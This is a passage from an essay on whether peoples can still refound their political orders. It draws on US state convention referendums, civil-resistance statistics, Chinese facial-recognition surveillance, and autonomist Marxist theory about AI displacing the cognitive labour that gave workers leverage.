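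The finding makes the American and Icelandic records look more unusual. Countries refound themselves often, but seldom by a legal route that citizens started. Many of the short-lived constitutions ended after coups or wars, or when a new ruler wanted his own. A high rate of replacement therefore does not prove that peoples have kept the capacity to refound, since rulers may be using it instead.

Elkins and colleagues also found that constitutions tend to last longer when they are easier to amend, when more groups helped make them, and when they are more detailed. People who can amend a constitution have less reason to replace it. This seems to apply to the American states, which amend their constitutions far more readily than the country amends its federal one. But these findings are correlations across countries, and calmer countries may simply write more flexible constitutions.

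### Why voters keep saying no

The state votes suggest that people are reasonably content. They get a chance to reconsider every decade or two, as Jefferson wished in 1816, and they choose to keep what they have. Their votes are better evidence of consent than the tacit consent Madison relied on, because voters answered a question. WCMU's *Michigan voters to decide if it's time for a constitutional convention* (2026) gave caution as one reason for Michigan's record.

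But the campaign in Michigan was mostly about the risks of a convention and hardly about the merits of the 1963 constitution. A coalition of unions, businesses and issue groups spent nearly $3 million against the convention (House 2026, *Michigan elections*) and warned that special interests could radically change the constitution. Protect MI Constitution told voters in a campaign leaflet, *A Recipe to Siphon Taxpayer Money from Public Schools* (2026), that a convention would cost nearly $80 million and privatise the schools. Planned Parenthood of Michigan and Right to Life of Michigan, which are on opposite sides of the abortion debate, both opposed it. Each had something to lose and neither could be sure who would control the delegates, though they cannot both have expected to lose on abortion.

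J.H. Snider, who runs the State Constitutional Convention Clearinghouse, argues that the groups that warn about special interests are often well-organised interests themselves, with arrangements in the present constitution they want to keep. He called the Rhode Island campaign of 2024 "disinformation" in the title of one article, and in another from 2026 he wrote of a "reverse accusation" in Michigan. This is a fair point about motives, although a group can have selfish reasons for giving a correct warning.

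Dailey reported that on the same night, Michigan voters approved a ban on campaign spending by utilities and large government contractors. This helps to separate the two readings, because people content with their political system do not usually pass such a measure, whereas people who fear organised money might well pass it and also refuse a convention. But the ban began as a citizens' petition, so voters could also have thought petitions were a safer way than a convention to change what they disliked.

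That second explanation works less well elsewhere. *The State Con-Con Papers* (Snider, 2021) covers votes in Iowa, Hawaii, New York, Rhode Island and Maryland, where citizens cannot propose constitutional amendments by petition. The convention question is their only constitutional way round the legislature, and voters in four of the five states have recently rejected it. An October poll published in CBS News Detroit's *Michigan voters oppose constitutional convention by nearly 2 to 1* (2026) also suggests that many people had no settled view. It found 51 per cent against and 26 per cent in favour, with nearly a quarter uncommitted, most of whom seem to have ended up voting no.

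Fear of capture probably explains a good part of the record, though nobody has measured how much. Michigan would have elected delegates from legislative districts, so Madison had reason to expect that legislators and their friends would win the seats. Another state could test the explanation by barring legislators or choosing some delegates at random. If the vote for a convention then rose sharply, that would show that people had been rejecting the process and not the idea of a new constitution.

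Oklahoma voters refused a convention in 1926, 1950 and 1970. In 1994 they voted on whether to remove the requirement to ask them every twenty years, and 52 per cent chose to keep it, according to Ballotpedia. A narrow majority apparently valued having the choice. This resembles Locke's idea of a people that keeps a right without using it, except that Oklahomans could use theirs without waiting for their government to dissolve.

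### Negri's objection to any legal route

Negri would not have accepted any of these procedures as constituent power, because they are run by officials, who hold constituted power. Officials set the number of signatures required, check them, decide whether the question is allowed, and count the votes. In Venezuela's constitution, for example, article 347 declares that the people hold "original constituent power", but article 348 lists those who may set it in motion, beginning with the president.

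A legal procedure for refounding may also weaken other kinds of action, as Negri had good reason to suspect. The more generous the procedure looks on paper, the easier it is to blame citizens for not using it. A government facing a million protesters can tell them to go home and collect signatures, and this will sound reasonable even if the government set a signature threshold that nobody has ever reached.

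Still, what people do by a legal route may be more than an amendment. *The Development of the Periodic State Constitutional Convention Referendum Since America’s Founding* describes the periodic question of whether to call a convention as a way to bypass the legislature, and connects it to the theory of constituent power. Some constitutions also provide for a convention without limiting what it can change. Alabama's, as quoted in Ballotpedia's *Rules about constitutional conventions in state constitutions*, says that nothing in its rules on calling a convention restricts what the convention may do to the constitution once it meets. By Colón-Ríos's test, which is based on how much changes, such a convention could refound the state even though a constitution had authorised it.

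A vote with a fixed date and an honest count is a limited form of popular power, and Negri's own theory also seems to need one. But such a vote lets people who belong to no movement take part, and Negri gives them little role.

### Leaders who ask for a new constitution

The other objection is that presidents will use these routes to remove courts and legislatures that limit them, as Maduro did in 2017. Ecuador's November 2025 vote on a constituent assembly, held under article 444, tested this objection. President Daniel Noboa, re-elected that April, was in conflict with the Constitutional Court over security laws it had suspended. In September he tried to call the vote without first letting the court review the question. The court stopped him, then allowed the vote after he submitted the question.

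On 16 November about 62 per cent of voters rejected the assembly. Voters also rejected Noboa's three other proposals, including one to allow foreign military bases, although he had campaigned hard for all of them. Under Ecuador's rules, the president could propose an assembly but needed the voters' consent to create it. Venezuela's articles do not clearly require that first vote, so Maduro was able to skip it.

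Requiring a vote at the start as well as at the end is therefore a considerable safeguard, and Bolivia requires both too. It works best against a leader whose support is limited. In April 2007, three months after Rafael Correa became president, 82 per cent of Ecuadorian voters approved the constituent assembly he had promised. That assembly moved against Congress, and in 2008 voters approved its constitution, which contains article 444.

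A constitution could go further and deny the president the right to start the process, leaving it to citizens' petitions and votes held at fixed intervals. That would suit Colón-Ríos's theory better than the South American constitutions do. Petitions also carry risks. In Switzerland, far-right groups that admired the new dictatorships, together with some Catholic conservatives, collected the signatures that led to the 1935 vote on a total revision. More than 70 per cent of voters rejected it. A ban on presidential proposals would probably have made little difference to Correa, since a leader backed by four-fifths of voters can find people to organise a petition.

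## What data on protest and repression show about popular capacity

If officials block every legal route to a new constitution, and elections cannot remove them, people who want one have to use strikes, boycotts and mass protests, or weapons. They may have every right to do so, but that doesn't show how likely they are to succeed. The best evidence on their chances comes from counts of past campaigns that two American political scientists began publishing in 2008.

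### How often campaigns succeed

Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nearly all of them aimed to bring down a regime, end a foreign occupation or secede from a state. The study defined a campaign as a series of connected actions with recognisable leaders, which excluded riots. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had visibly contributed to the result. By this measure, 53 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of violent ones.

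The labels are rough, because some movements, such as the African National Congress in South Africa, used both methods. The list also leaves out movements for social and economic reform, including the American civil rights movement. That omission helps in judging whether peoples can refound their political order, because it leaves mostly campaigns that sought to change who ruled.

In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) later found almost the same split. Of the 565 campaigns that began and ended between 1900 and 2019, about 51 per cent of the nonviolent ones and 26 per cent of the violent ones succeeded outright.

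Researchers now dispute whether unarmed campaigns are more likely to win than violent ones. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, re-examined the statistics in Chenoweth and Stephan's book *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which grew out of the article. They report that the book misstated some results in favour of nonviolence, and that nonviolence's advantage does not hold up under modest changes to the analysis. Chenoweth and Stephan posted thirteen pages of corrected tables in April 2026. Chenoweth's *Data Projects* also lists an August paper by the pair whose title describes the evidence as "surprisingly strong". Even if Crabtree and Holbein are right, many unarmed campaigns did win, and that matters more than the comparison with violence for judging what a people can do.

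A bigger problem for that purpose is that some campaigns were never recorded. If police arrest forty people at their first meeting, there may never be a campaign for historians to find. Stephan and Chenoweth call this the major limitation of their study. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak 2023) reproduced their results but also discussed how such cases could have escaped notice. A success rate of about half therefore describes campaigns that grew large enough to attract attention. People who are only thinking of starting a campaign have a lower chance of success, but nobody knows how much lower.

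### Soldiers who refuse

Most explanations of why unarmed people win start from the fact that rulers depend on police, soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse to obey. Chenoweth gives the example of Serbia in 2000, where security forces ignored orders to shoot at demonstrators. In Sudan in 2019, unions and professional associations stopped cooperating with the government, and in South Africa many white business owners eventually spoke up for the anti-apartheid movement.

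Stephan and Chenoweth tested the idea by recording whether orders went unexecuted on a large scale during each campaign, ignoring ordinary desertions. They report that such defections made nonviolent campaigns forty-six times more likely to succeed, a figure that compares odds rather than probabilities. If a campaign without defections had a 50 per cent chance of success, multiplying its odds by forty-six would raise that chance to about 98 per cent. The estimate comes from only 94 campaigns, so its exact size is unreliable, but the effect is clearly large. They found no significant effect among violent campaigns.

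Two of Stephan and Chenoweth's other results fit the theory less well. They had expected soldiers to defect more readily to unarmed movements than to armed ones, but found no significant difference. Soldiers also defected in only about 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns. In the rest, they suggest, civilians and bureaucrats may have changed sides instead, as in many of the revolutions of 1989.

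Their data also don't show whether the defections or the regime's collapse came first. They recorded each campaign once, at its peak, and noted any defection up to the end. A conscript who expects the government to fall soon has a good reason not to shoot on its behalf, so some defections may have resulted from the regime's collapse.

In Bangladesh in 2024, the size of the protests and the army's refusal to suppress them probably both contributed to the government's fall. Security forces killed hundreds of protesters in July, and the killings brought more people into the streets. In early August the army's commanders decided that their troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew, and the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled the country. The army's refusal ensured her fall, but it might not have refused if the crowds had stayed small.

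Governments can also make defection less likely by choosing whom they depend on. In 2011 Bahrain's monarchy crushed a nonviolent movement with a police force that included many foreign recruits, while Saudi troops arrived to support the monarchy.

East Timor, which Indonesia invaded in 1975, was in an even worse position. The invasion and occupation killed nearly a third of the population, and Indonesia needed little from the survivors. After Indonesian troops shot more than 200 people at a funeral procession in Dili in 1991, the resistance turned to people whose cooperation Indonesia did need. Timorese students worked with Indonesian opponents of the dictator, Suharto, and their supporters abroad lobbied the governments that armed him. The US Congress cut funding for Indonesian military training in 1992. Suharto fell in 1998, and the following year almost 80 per cent of Timorese voters chose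 independence. To win, the Timorese needed help from people with more leverage over Indonesia, and a population whose rulers no longer needed human enforcers might have to look for similar help.

### The fall in success rates since 2010

Campaigns have become more common and less successful. People launched 96 nonviolent campaigns of this ambitious kind between 2010 and 2019, up from 60 in the decade before. Chenoweth's figures for their success can be compared with one from a press report on the same Harvard data, which Chief Organizer's *Protests Aren't Movements* (2022) quotes, and another from the Nonviolent Action Lab, a Harvard research group that Chenoweth directs.

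| Source | Which campaigns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chenoweth | Nonviolent, 1990s | Up to 65% succeeded |
| Chenoweth | Nonviolent, since 2010 | Under 34% succeeded |
| Chenoweth | Violent, since 2010 | 8% succeeded |
| Press report in Chief Organizer | Nonviolent, early 2020s | About one in six succeeded |
| Nonviolent Action Lab | Mass movements demanding democracy, since 2010 | About 90% defeated |

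The last row covers a narrower group of movements, so it does not contradict the others. In 2022 Chenoweth wrote that success rates were the lowest in more than a century. Chenoweth's data end in 2021, after two years in which the pandemic kept many people at home.

In 2020 Chenoweth mainly blamed changes in the movements. In the 1990s the average campaign involved 2.7 per cent of the population at its peak, compared with only 1.3 per cent since 2010. Organisers relied too much on demonstrations, which are easy to call at short notice through social media, and too little on methods that disrupt the economy. More than half of the nonviolent movements of the 2010s also had a violent fringe, up from about a third, and this gave governments an excuse for repression.

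Governments had changed too, and Chenoweth's 2022 article gives more attention to a standard set of repressive methods that had spread over the previous fifteen years. According to Peace Science Digest, 92 per cent of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 faced some lethal violence, compared with 80 per cent between 1900 and 2006. New technology is unlikely to have started the decline, because Chenoweth and Shay, in *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, date it from 2001, before most people had smartphones or most police forces had facial recognition.

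The success rate may have fallen partly for reasons other than a loss of popular power. If social media make it easier to gather a crowd, weaker campaigns will start and then fail. Researchers can also find small failures today that would have left little trace in 1950. Both would lower the success rate. Average turnout has also fallen, as one would expect if more weak campaigns were entering the record.

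Since then, popular movements have brought down governments in Sri Lanka, Bangladesh, Nepal and Madagascar. In *Why Gen-Z Is Rising*, Chenoweth and Cebul (2026) note that these movements did well when governments have generally had the advantage. They draw on an earlier study of 209 nonviolent campaigns between 1990 and 2020, in which campaigns with mostly young people on the front lines were more than twice as likely to succeed as those with very few. Youthful campaigns also met harsher repression, although they were no more violent than others. It is too early to tell whether the recent victories have ended the decline, because they are easier to remember than the failures of the same years.

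### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Counts of campaigns cannot measure how often surveillance stops people from protesting at all. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) estimate this for China. They used a database built from news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly three million government contracts and found about 28,000 between facial-recognition firms and the police or other security agencies. One contract, in Heilongjiang province, called for a system that covered at least 30 million people. For each quarter, they matched unrest to purchases in each prefecture, an administrative area that usually consists of a city and its surroundings.

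Simply comparing unrest in places with more and less surveillance would have been misleading. Police who expect trouble buy more equipment, so the places with the most surveillance may also have the most unrest, even if surveillance reduces it.

The first question was whether unrest leads security agencies to buy more facial recognition. Where unrest was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how far figures typically lie from their average), agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly beforehand, which suggests that officials were reacting to events. But something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the spending.

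Beraja and colleagues dealt with this by using the weather. If people in several cities are angry on the same day and a thunderstorm clears the streets in one of them, the difference in unrest between that city and the others is partly an accident that police did not plan for. The researchers took 18 weather measures and used a statistical procedure to find the combinations that best predicted local unrest, given whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Unrest predicted this way also led to purchases, and the estimated effect was nearly twice as large.

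They used the weather again to test whether the technology worked. On days when conditions favoured unrest, they compared prefectures whose police already had a lot of facial recognition with prefectures whose police had little. An extra standard deviation of past purchases reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter, or by about half when the police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Neither cameras alone nor AI that public hospitals, schools and banks had bought had this effect, so local governments' liking for new technology does not seem to explain the result.

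Repression also helped the industry. Firms that won a security contract after local unrest produced almost 50 per cent more software two years later, including products for ordinary businesses, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Other governments could then buy tools whose development Chinese police had funded.

The evidence that unrest leads to purchases is stronger than the evidence that purchases reduce unrest, because the weather varied by chance but the amount of facial recognition a prefecture already owned did not. Beraja and colleagues found that past unrest, police hiring and the career ambitions of local leaders did not explain the difference, but something they could not measure might. The result also falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in the simplest test, though it meets it once they account for population. They do not claim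 that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

Only about a quarter of the events were protests, and most local disputes are very different from a campaign to replace the government. But large campaigns usually grow out of small ones. If police can identify the first few hundred people who turn up, the rest may never find out how many of their neighbours agree with them. The recorded success rate could then rise while people became less able to resist, because only the strongest movements would get far enough to be counted.

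Beraja and colleagues also found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. The change was modest, but a department with fewer patrol officers has fewer people who could refuse an order.

### Newer surveillance and internet shutdowns

The Chinese contracts date from 2013 to 2019, when the software mostly matched faces. Language models can now help with other surveillance tasks. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) points out that widely available models can sort messages by content, map who knows whom and write code, and that states already use systems built from such components. Russia's Oculus project, for example, automatically detects banned material and monitors the people who share it. The study also cites an OpenAI report on a group of users with apparent links to a state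 who were using the company's models to develop surveillance software.

New surveillance tools could remove a limit that used to protect dissidents, the cost of paying people to read and listen. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees in 1989, in a country of 16 million. They knew a great deal about the opposition, but the government still fell, partly because its leaders hesitated to order their forces to shoot. Evidence of what the new tools can do therefore does not yet show how much unrest they prevent.

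Governments also shut down the internet, which is a much cruder method. The digital-rights group Access Now counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. Armed conflict was the most common trigger, followed by protest. In Bangladesh, one of these countries, Sheikh Hasina fell from power less than three weeks after her government cut the connection. Tanzania's government shut down the internet on election day in October 2025 and survived, after a crackdown that killed more than a thousand people, according to Chenoweth and Cebul.

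It is hard to tell from such cases whether shutdowns work, because governments tend to use them when they are most frightened. Shutdowns will therefore coincide with large protests whether they help or not, just as police cameras coincide with unrest. They are also expensive, since shops, banks and government offices lose their connection too, and they can make people angrier, as Nepal's ban on social media did. Facial recognition has none of these drawbacks for a government, so it may be a greater danger to popular movements than shutdowns, though it is less dramatic.

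### When protesters have the tools

There is good evidence that digital tools have helped people to protest. Beraja and colleagues cite several studies that found this effect, including one by Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova on the Russian protests over the parliamentary election of December 2011. The social network VK first spread among students who happened to be at university with its founder, so some cities had more users largely because those students came from there. In cities with 10 per cent more users, about 19 per cent more people protested.

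Protesters had used VK to gather in 2011, but a few years later its founder lost control of the company to owners close to the Kremlin, and Russian police began to prosecute people for what they posted on it. Chenoweth argues that easier communication generally makes surveillance easier too. Protesters can sometimes evade surveillance for a while, as young people in Hong Kong did in 2019 by finding new ways to avoid identification, but the authorities later arrested many of the movement's main organisers.

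The evidence that AI helps protesters is still mostly anecdotal. After Venezuela's disputed election of July 2024, the government arrested journalists, so some news organisations had computer-generated presenters read their reports to keep reporters off screen. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* mentions reports that the Venezuelan government may itself have used artificial newscasters to spread disinformation. Human rights groups have also trained software to search thousands of hours of video from Syria for banned weapons.

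Documenting abuse can matter a great deal. A British film-maker recorded the killings in Dili in 1991, and the pictures helped turn foreign opinion against Indonesia. But the film took effect slowly, and only because Indonesia needed foreign governments that cared about their voters' reactions. Police get results from surveillance the same day, without having to persuade anyone. Protesters and police can both use AI, but if their software is equally good, the police probably gain more because they can make arrests.

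### After a ruler falls

In Chenoweth's data, a campaign succeeds when it overthrows a government or wins territorial independence. Independence nearly always brings a new constitution, so those victories are refoundings, though often by a small elite. Removing a president, however, may leave the whole political order in place. The overall success rate therefore overstates how often people have replaced a constitution.

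Chenoweth describes Sudan in 2019 as a dramatic victory because Omar al-Bashir lost power after thirty years. But the generals who removed him shared power with civilians only until October 2021, when they took all of it, and in April 2023 the army went to war with a paramilitary force that had been its partner. The Sudanese people had shown that they could bring down a ruler, but they could not make the army and the paramilitaries accept a new order, largely because of the same soldiers whose defection had helped them.

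Chenoweth and Cebul find a similar gap in the results of youth movements. Countries where many young people took part in a campaign tended to be more democratic afterwards, but youth unemployment, often one of the original grievances, did not improve. They think the outcome depends heavily on whether people keep up the pressure during the transition, when the old elite has the most to gain if they go home. IGCC's *Protest and Change in an Undemocratic Moment* also argues that lasting gains require people to keep challenging politics as usual after the first wave of protest, and gives Chile as an example of how hard this is.

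This partly supports Kalyvas, who wanted popular action to continue after the founding, and Wolin's warning about how quickly professionals take over. A better test would need a new dataset that records, for each successful campaign, whether a new constitution followed, who wrote it, whether the public could reject it, and how long it lasted.

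## Networked labour as a constituent subject when AI does cognitive work

Rulers depend on workers as well as soldiers, as Sudan's unions showed in 2019, and Negri's theory relies on that dependence. Hyland objected that *Insurgencies* never identifies who holds constituent power today. Negri's eventual answer, the multitude, gave special importance to people who work with language, knowledge and computer networks. He and other Italian theorists reached this answer through a few pages Karl Marx wrote in 1858.

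### Marx's Fragment on Machines

The "Fragment on Machines" comes from the *Grundrisse*, notebooks that Marx never published. Marx starts with machinery's effect on skill. A carpenter guides her own plane, and the result depends on her hands. In an automatic mill, the machinery does the skilled part, while the worker watches it and steps in when something jams. Scientists and engineers supplied the knowledge in the design, and the worker may understand little of it. Marx wrote that the knowledge and skill of "the social brain" are thus absorbed into fixed capital, the machines and buildings that a firm uses repeatedly.

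This conflicted with Marx's usual way of measuring wealth. He held that goods exchange roughly according to the labour time needed to make them, so a coat that takes twice as long to make as a shirt is worth about two shirts. But suppose ten people minding looms produce as much cloth as a thousand hand weavers. Their output depends mostly on the state of science and little on the hours they work. Marx concluded that labour time must then stop being the measure of wealth. Owners would still measure wealth by labour time while doing all they could to reduce it. He expected this contradiction to make production for exchange break down, after which everyone would have time for art and science.

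Marx called the social knowledge on which production comes to depend the "general intellect", writing the phrase in English. Virno (2001), in *General intellect*, wondered whether it was a reply to Rousseau's general will. *On the origins of Marx’s general intellect* instead finds its source in the British campaigns for popular education of the 1820s, which a London magazine praised for benefiting the "general intellect of the country".

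*Marx against Marx* argues that the Fragment is mainly about fixed capital and that it does not fit the rest of Marx's thought. The first point seems right, since Marx discusses machinery throughout and mentions the general intellect only in passing. It is also a problem for Virno and Negri, whose argument requires the general intellect to exist outside the machines.

### Virno's speakers and immaterial labour

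Virno thought that Marx's prediction had come true without the revolution. Knowledge had become the main productive force, but the time it saved took the form of redundancy, early retirement and unemployment. He blamed part of the confusion on Marx, who had placed the general intellect entirely in machinery and overlooked the form it takes in living people. Even in a highly automated car plant, such as Fiat's at Melfi in southern Italy, production depended on workers talking to one another and solving problems together.

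Virno called this shared ability "mass intellectuality". It includes language, memory, the disposition to learn and the power of abstraction, which nearly everyone has, so his model was the ordinary speaker rather than the scientist. He also claimed that these abilities "cannot be objectified in machinery", and much of the later theory depends on this claim. In his view, a firm could own the books its staff had written, but it could not own their ability to write the next one or build a substitute for it.

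Negri was doing similar work in Paris. Mezzadra recounts how Negri and the researchers Antonella Corsani and Maurizio Lazzarato revived the workerist practice of going out to study how people worked, this time across a whole metropolitan area. Their term "immaterial labour" covers work that produces information, communication or relationships, such as designing a website or calming an angry customer. Hardt and Negri compared it to factory labour in Marx's day, which employed a minority but was changing how everyone else worked. They never claimed that most people did immaterial labour.

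### From cooperation to constituent power

Negri (1992), in *Twenty Theses on Marx*, argued that since 1968 cooperation had come before capital and no longer depended on an owner to set it up. In free software, for example, programmers who have never met correct one another's code in a public archive, and a company later builds a product on the result. The company did not organise their cooperation and may not understand how it works.

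Negri's political conclusion needs several steps:

1. Production depends on people's ability to speak, learn and solve problems together.
2. These abilities stay in people, so an owner cannot buy a substitute for them.
3. People organise this cooperation themselves, and owners take part of the proceeds afterwards.
4. People can therefore halt production by refusing to cooperate.
5. They can also use the same abilities to run workplaces and services without owners or officials.

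A population that can stop the old order and operate a new one can refound its country. Negri concluded that because people cooperate every day, their constituent power "acts always and everywhere" and is no longer confined to revolutions. Virno, more cautiously, thought the general intellect could support a public sphere outside the state only if it broke free of wage labour, which required such a public sphere to exist already.

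The last two steps were doubtful even before AI. Programmers can cooperate on code because anyone who dislikes a decision may copy the project and go elsewhere, but the residents of a city cannot do this with a shared water supply. Even workers whom an employer cannot do without can strike effectively only if they stop at the same time and can feed themselves while they wait. Tiziana Terranova, a media theorist influenced by workerism, now accepts that labour no longer unites people politically as it once did. In *Undead Digital Labor and the General Intellect* (Terranova and de Zeeuw), she says that race, sex and colonial history divide workers too deeply for a shared relation to capital to unite them.

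### AI as a record of other people's work

The Italian philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli starts from an old observation that people usually simplify a job before anyone can mechanise it. In the 1790s Gaspard de Prony had to produce enormous mathematical tables for the French government. He divided the work so that a few mathematicians chose the formulas and dozens of clerks only added and subtracted. Charles Babbage saw that a machine could do the clerks' part, and designed his Difference Engine, a forerunner of the computer, to do it.

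*The Automation of General Intelligence* (Pasquinelli, 2023) extends this history to AI. A machine-learning model adjusts itself by trial and error until it reproduces the patterns in its training data, which are largely a record of what people have written, drawn, translated and labelled. Pasquinelli therefore sees AI as a crystallised form of collective labour. He considers large models trained on text and images the closest thing yet to the mechanised general intellect imagined in the industrial age.

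This account explains machine translation well, since the systems learned from millions of sentences that human translators had translated. It explains less of what newer models can do, because developers also train them on problems whose answers a program checks, for instance by running the code a model has written. People wrote the problems and the checker, but the model may find a method that nobody had recorded. The share of its ability that comes directly from people's work probably falls as this kind of training grows.

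On either account, Virno's claim about what machinery cannot absorb has held up poorly. Language models now converse, learn a new notation from a few examples and complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day. When Daniël de Zeeuw asked Terranova how far AI vindicated Marx on this point, she answered "Absolutely". Virno might have said that a model imitates speech without drawing on a living faculty of language. That may be so, but an employer can decide whether to replace a copywriter without settling the question.

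AI can also weaken the step about self-organised cooperation without replacing any workers. A taxi app decides which driver collects which passenger, so drivers don't need to talk to one another. Pasquinelli argues that in such companies the software has replaced the managers first. Firms have taken back the job of organising cooperation, which Negri believed they had lost.

### Capital without workers

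In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff call AI, on its current course, an ultimate weapon for capital. They say it will either make humanity obsolete or turn people into enhanced beings who work for wages forever, and they see communist revolution as the only way out.

Marx held that profit comes from human labour and that a machine only passes on the value of the work that went into building it, so a fully automated economy would have no source of profit. *Inhuman Power* replies that Marx was thinking of machines that could do one job. An AGI that could learn any job, as a person can, might count as a worker in his sense, and owners could accumulate capital from its labour. The political danger does not depend on Marx's theory of value. If machines can do nearly all the work, owners lose little when people refuse to do it.

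The book is aimed at Negri's side of the Marxist tradition. In remarks published by DigiLabour, Dyer-Witheford recalls that the workerists of the 1960s saw machinery as a weapon managers used against workers. He thinks their successors replaced this suspicion with an "upbeat insistence" that people could take computers and networks for themselves.

### The autonomist replies

Negri had taken up the question in a 2017 talk, two years before *Inhuman Power* appeared. Negri (2019) said in *The Appropriation of Fixed Capital* that "without living labour, there is no algorithm." His example was PageRank, Google's original method of ordering search results. It ranks a page by counting the links to it, and gives more weight to links from pages that rank highly. Each link records somebody's judgement that a page was worth visiting, so the ranking absorbs new human intelligence every day, whereas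 an industrial machine contains only the intelligence of its designers.

Negri's example is well chosen, because PageRank would soon become useless if people stopped making links. An existing language model, by contrast, would still translate contracts and write code if everyone stopped publishing tomorrow, though it would lack information about later events. People who withheld their writing would mainly hinder the training of the next model, and developers could partly make up for the loss with text from other models.

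In *Vectors for Workers*, Pasquinelli (2025) calls the release of ChatGPT the symbolic end of the hope that a knowledge society would make everyone prosperous. Programmers who once saw themselves as hackers are now among the "microworkers", who do small repetitive tasks online for AI platforms. He thinks such workers remain rebellious, and cites studies of how delivery riders and others trick or evade the software that directs them.

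He also suggests that AI is partly an attempt to neutralise cognitive workers and the global protest movements, as employers once used machines against strikers. This applies the workerist rule that new machinery is a response to workers' struggle. The timing makes this doubtful, since programmers and copywriters were rarely striking when companies began to invest heavily in language models. Terranova's simpler explanation is that firms automate where labour is expensive.

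Larry Lohmann (2026), in *Labour, Machines and Energy in Capital’s Ecology*, looks for living labour further down the supply chain and argues that AI relies on seizures of energy, water, minerals and unpaid work. This usefully corrects the picture of software running by itself. Miners, electricians and people who live near a proposed data centre can all obstruct it without being knowledge workers. But Lohmann also dismisses as false propaganda the claim that developers could reach AGI by building ever larger systems. A theory of popular power should not depend on the prediction that they can't, because if that prediction failed, the people the theory is meant to reassure would have nothing to fall back on.

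Pasquinelli reports the feminist Silvia Federici's criticism of Hardt and Negri's optimism. Federici points out that automation has barely touched domestic and care work. Nurses and carers may therefore remain indispensable for longer than programmers, but it is still difficult for them to strike because patients and children are the first to suffer.

### What people made, what they are owed and what they can withhold

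These replies often fail to distinguish three claims about AI. The first is that people made the knowledge it uses. The second is that they are therefore owed something, such as payment or a share in control. The third is that they still have leverage, because the system would fail without them. The first two can be true without the third. The masons who built a cathedral, for example, may have been underpaid, but once it was finished they could not close it by refusing to work.

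Pasquinelli and Terranova make a good case for the first claim. American courts have recently tested a version of the second. In June 2025 a federal judge held that the AI company Anthropic could lawfully train models on books it had bought but had no right to build a library from pirated copies. The company then agreed to pay about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each pirated book. The authors' legal claim was therefore valuable, but the settlement gave them no say over what the models do, and they could not have stopped a model by refusing to write.

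A people's ability to refound its political order depends only on its leverage. A population might have an excellent claim to the wealth that AI produces and still be unable to enforce that claim.

### Evidence from payrolls and code

Employers' need for human cognitive workers is partly measurable. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), used monthly records up to July 2025 from ADP, a large American payroll company, covering millions of workers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compared changes in employment within the same firm so that a company's general troubles would not distort the result. Since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall.

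Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger studied résumés and job advertisements from about 285,000 American firms in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025). They counted a firm as having adopted AI if it had advertised for staff to install it. Junior employment fell in those firms compared with others, mostly because they hired fewer junior workers rather than dismissed more.

Neither study proves that AI was the cause. Technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, and firms that cut back often start with beginners. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Their *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) reports that chatbots had almost no effect on either by 2024. All these data predate the much more capable models of 2026.

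If the American findings are right, employers still need experienced staff, so those staff keep most of their bargaining power. But employers are not training the people who would have replaced them in ten years, so firms will have a growing reason to automate the senior work too.

*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. A strike by DeepMind's engineers would therefore have held up most changes. It would not have shut down the models already in service, so the harm to the company would have been gradual, as its competitors moved ahead.

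The 88 per cent is also a share of changes, not a count of people. Suppose that ten engineers each steer one AI system, and that better software later lets one engineer steer all ten. Every change would still need a human, so the figure would stay at 100 per cent even though nine people had left. The remaining engineer would be very hard to replace, but the company could easily watch her and keep her happy at little expense, and her refusal would not amount to a popular movement.

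### Strikes over AI and their results

Hollywood's writers have done best so far. About 11,500 members of the Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under the agreement that ended the strike, studios could not credit AI as a writer or require writers to use it, and had to tell writers when material they were given was AI-generated. The writers used their leverage over future scripts to win these terms, but the agreement did not settle whether studios could train AI on old scripts, and the guild reserved its right to object.

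Video-game performers went further in a strike that began in July 2024 and lasted about eleven months. Their contract requires consent before a company uses a digital replica of a performer's voice or body. It also lets performers suspend that consent during a strike, so a company may not use their replicas to produce new lines. This comes close to restoring the power to withhold labour after a machine has learned to do it. But the protection exists only by contract, and it cannot stop a studio from developing a synthetic voice that resembles no particular person.

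The people who label data and check answers for AI companies have had much less success. In May 2023 more than 150 of them, along with content moderators, voted in Nairobi to form a union. In March 2024 Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, closed to workers in Kenya at short notice. The closure showed how easily such a company could leave, though it was not a response to a strike. Moderators did win a ruling in September 2024 that Kenyan courts could hear their case against Meta, Facebook's owner, but the ruling did not restore the jobs they had lost.

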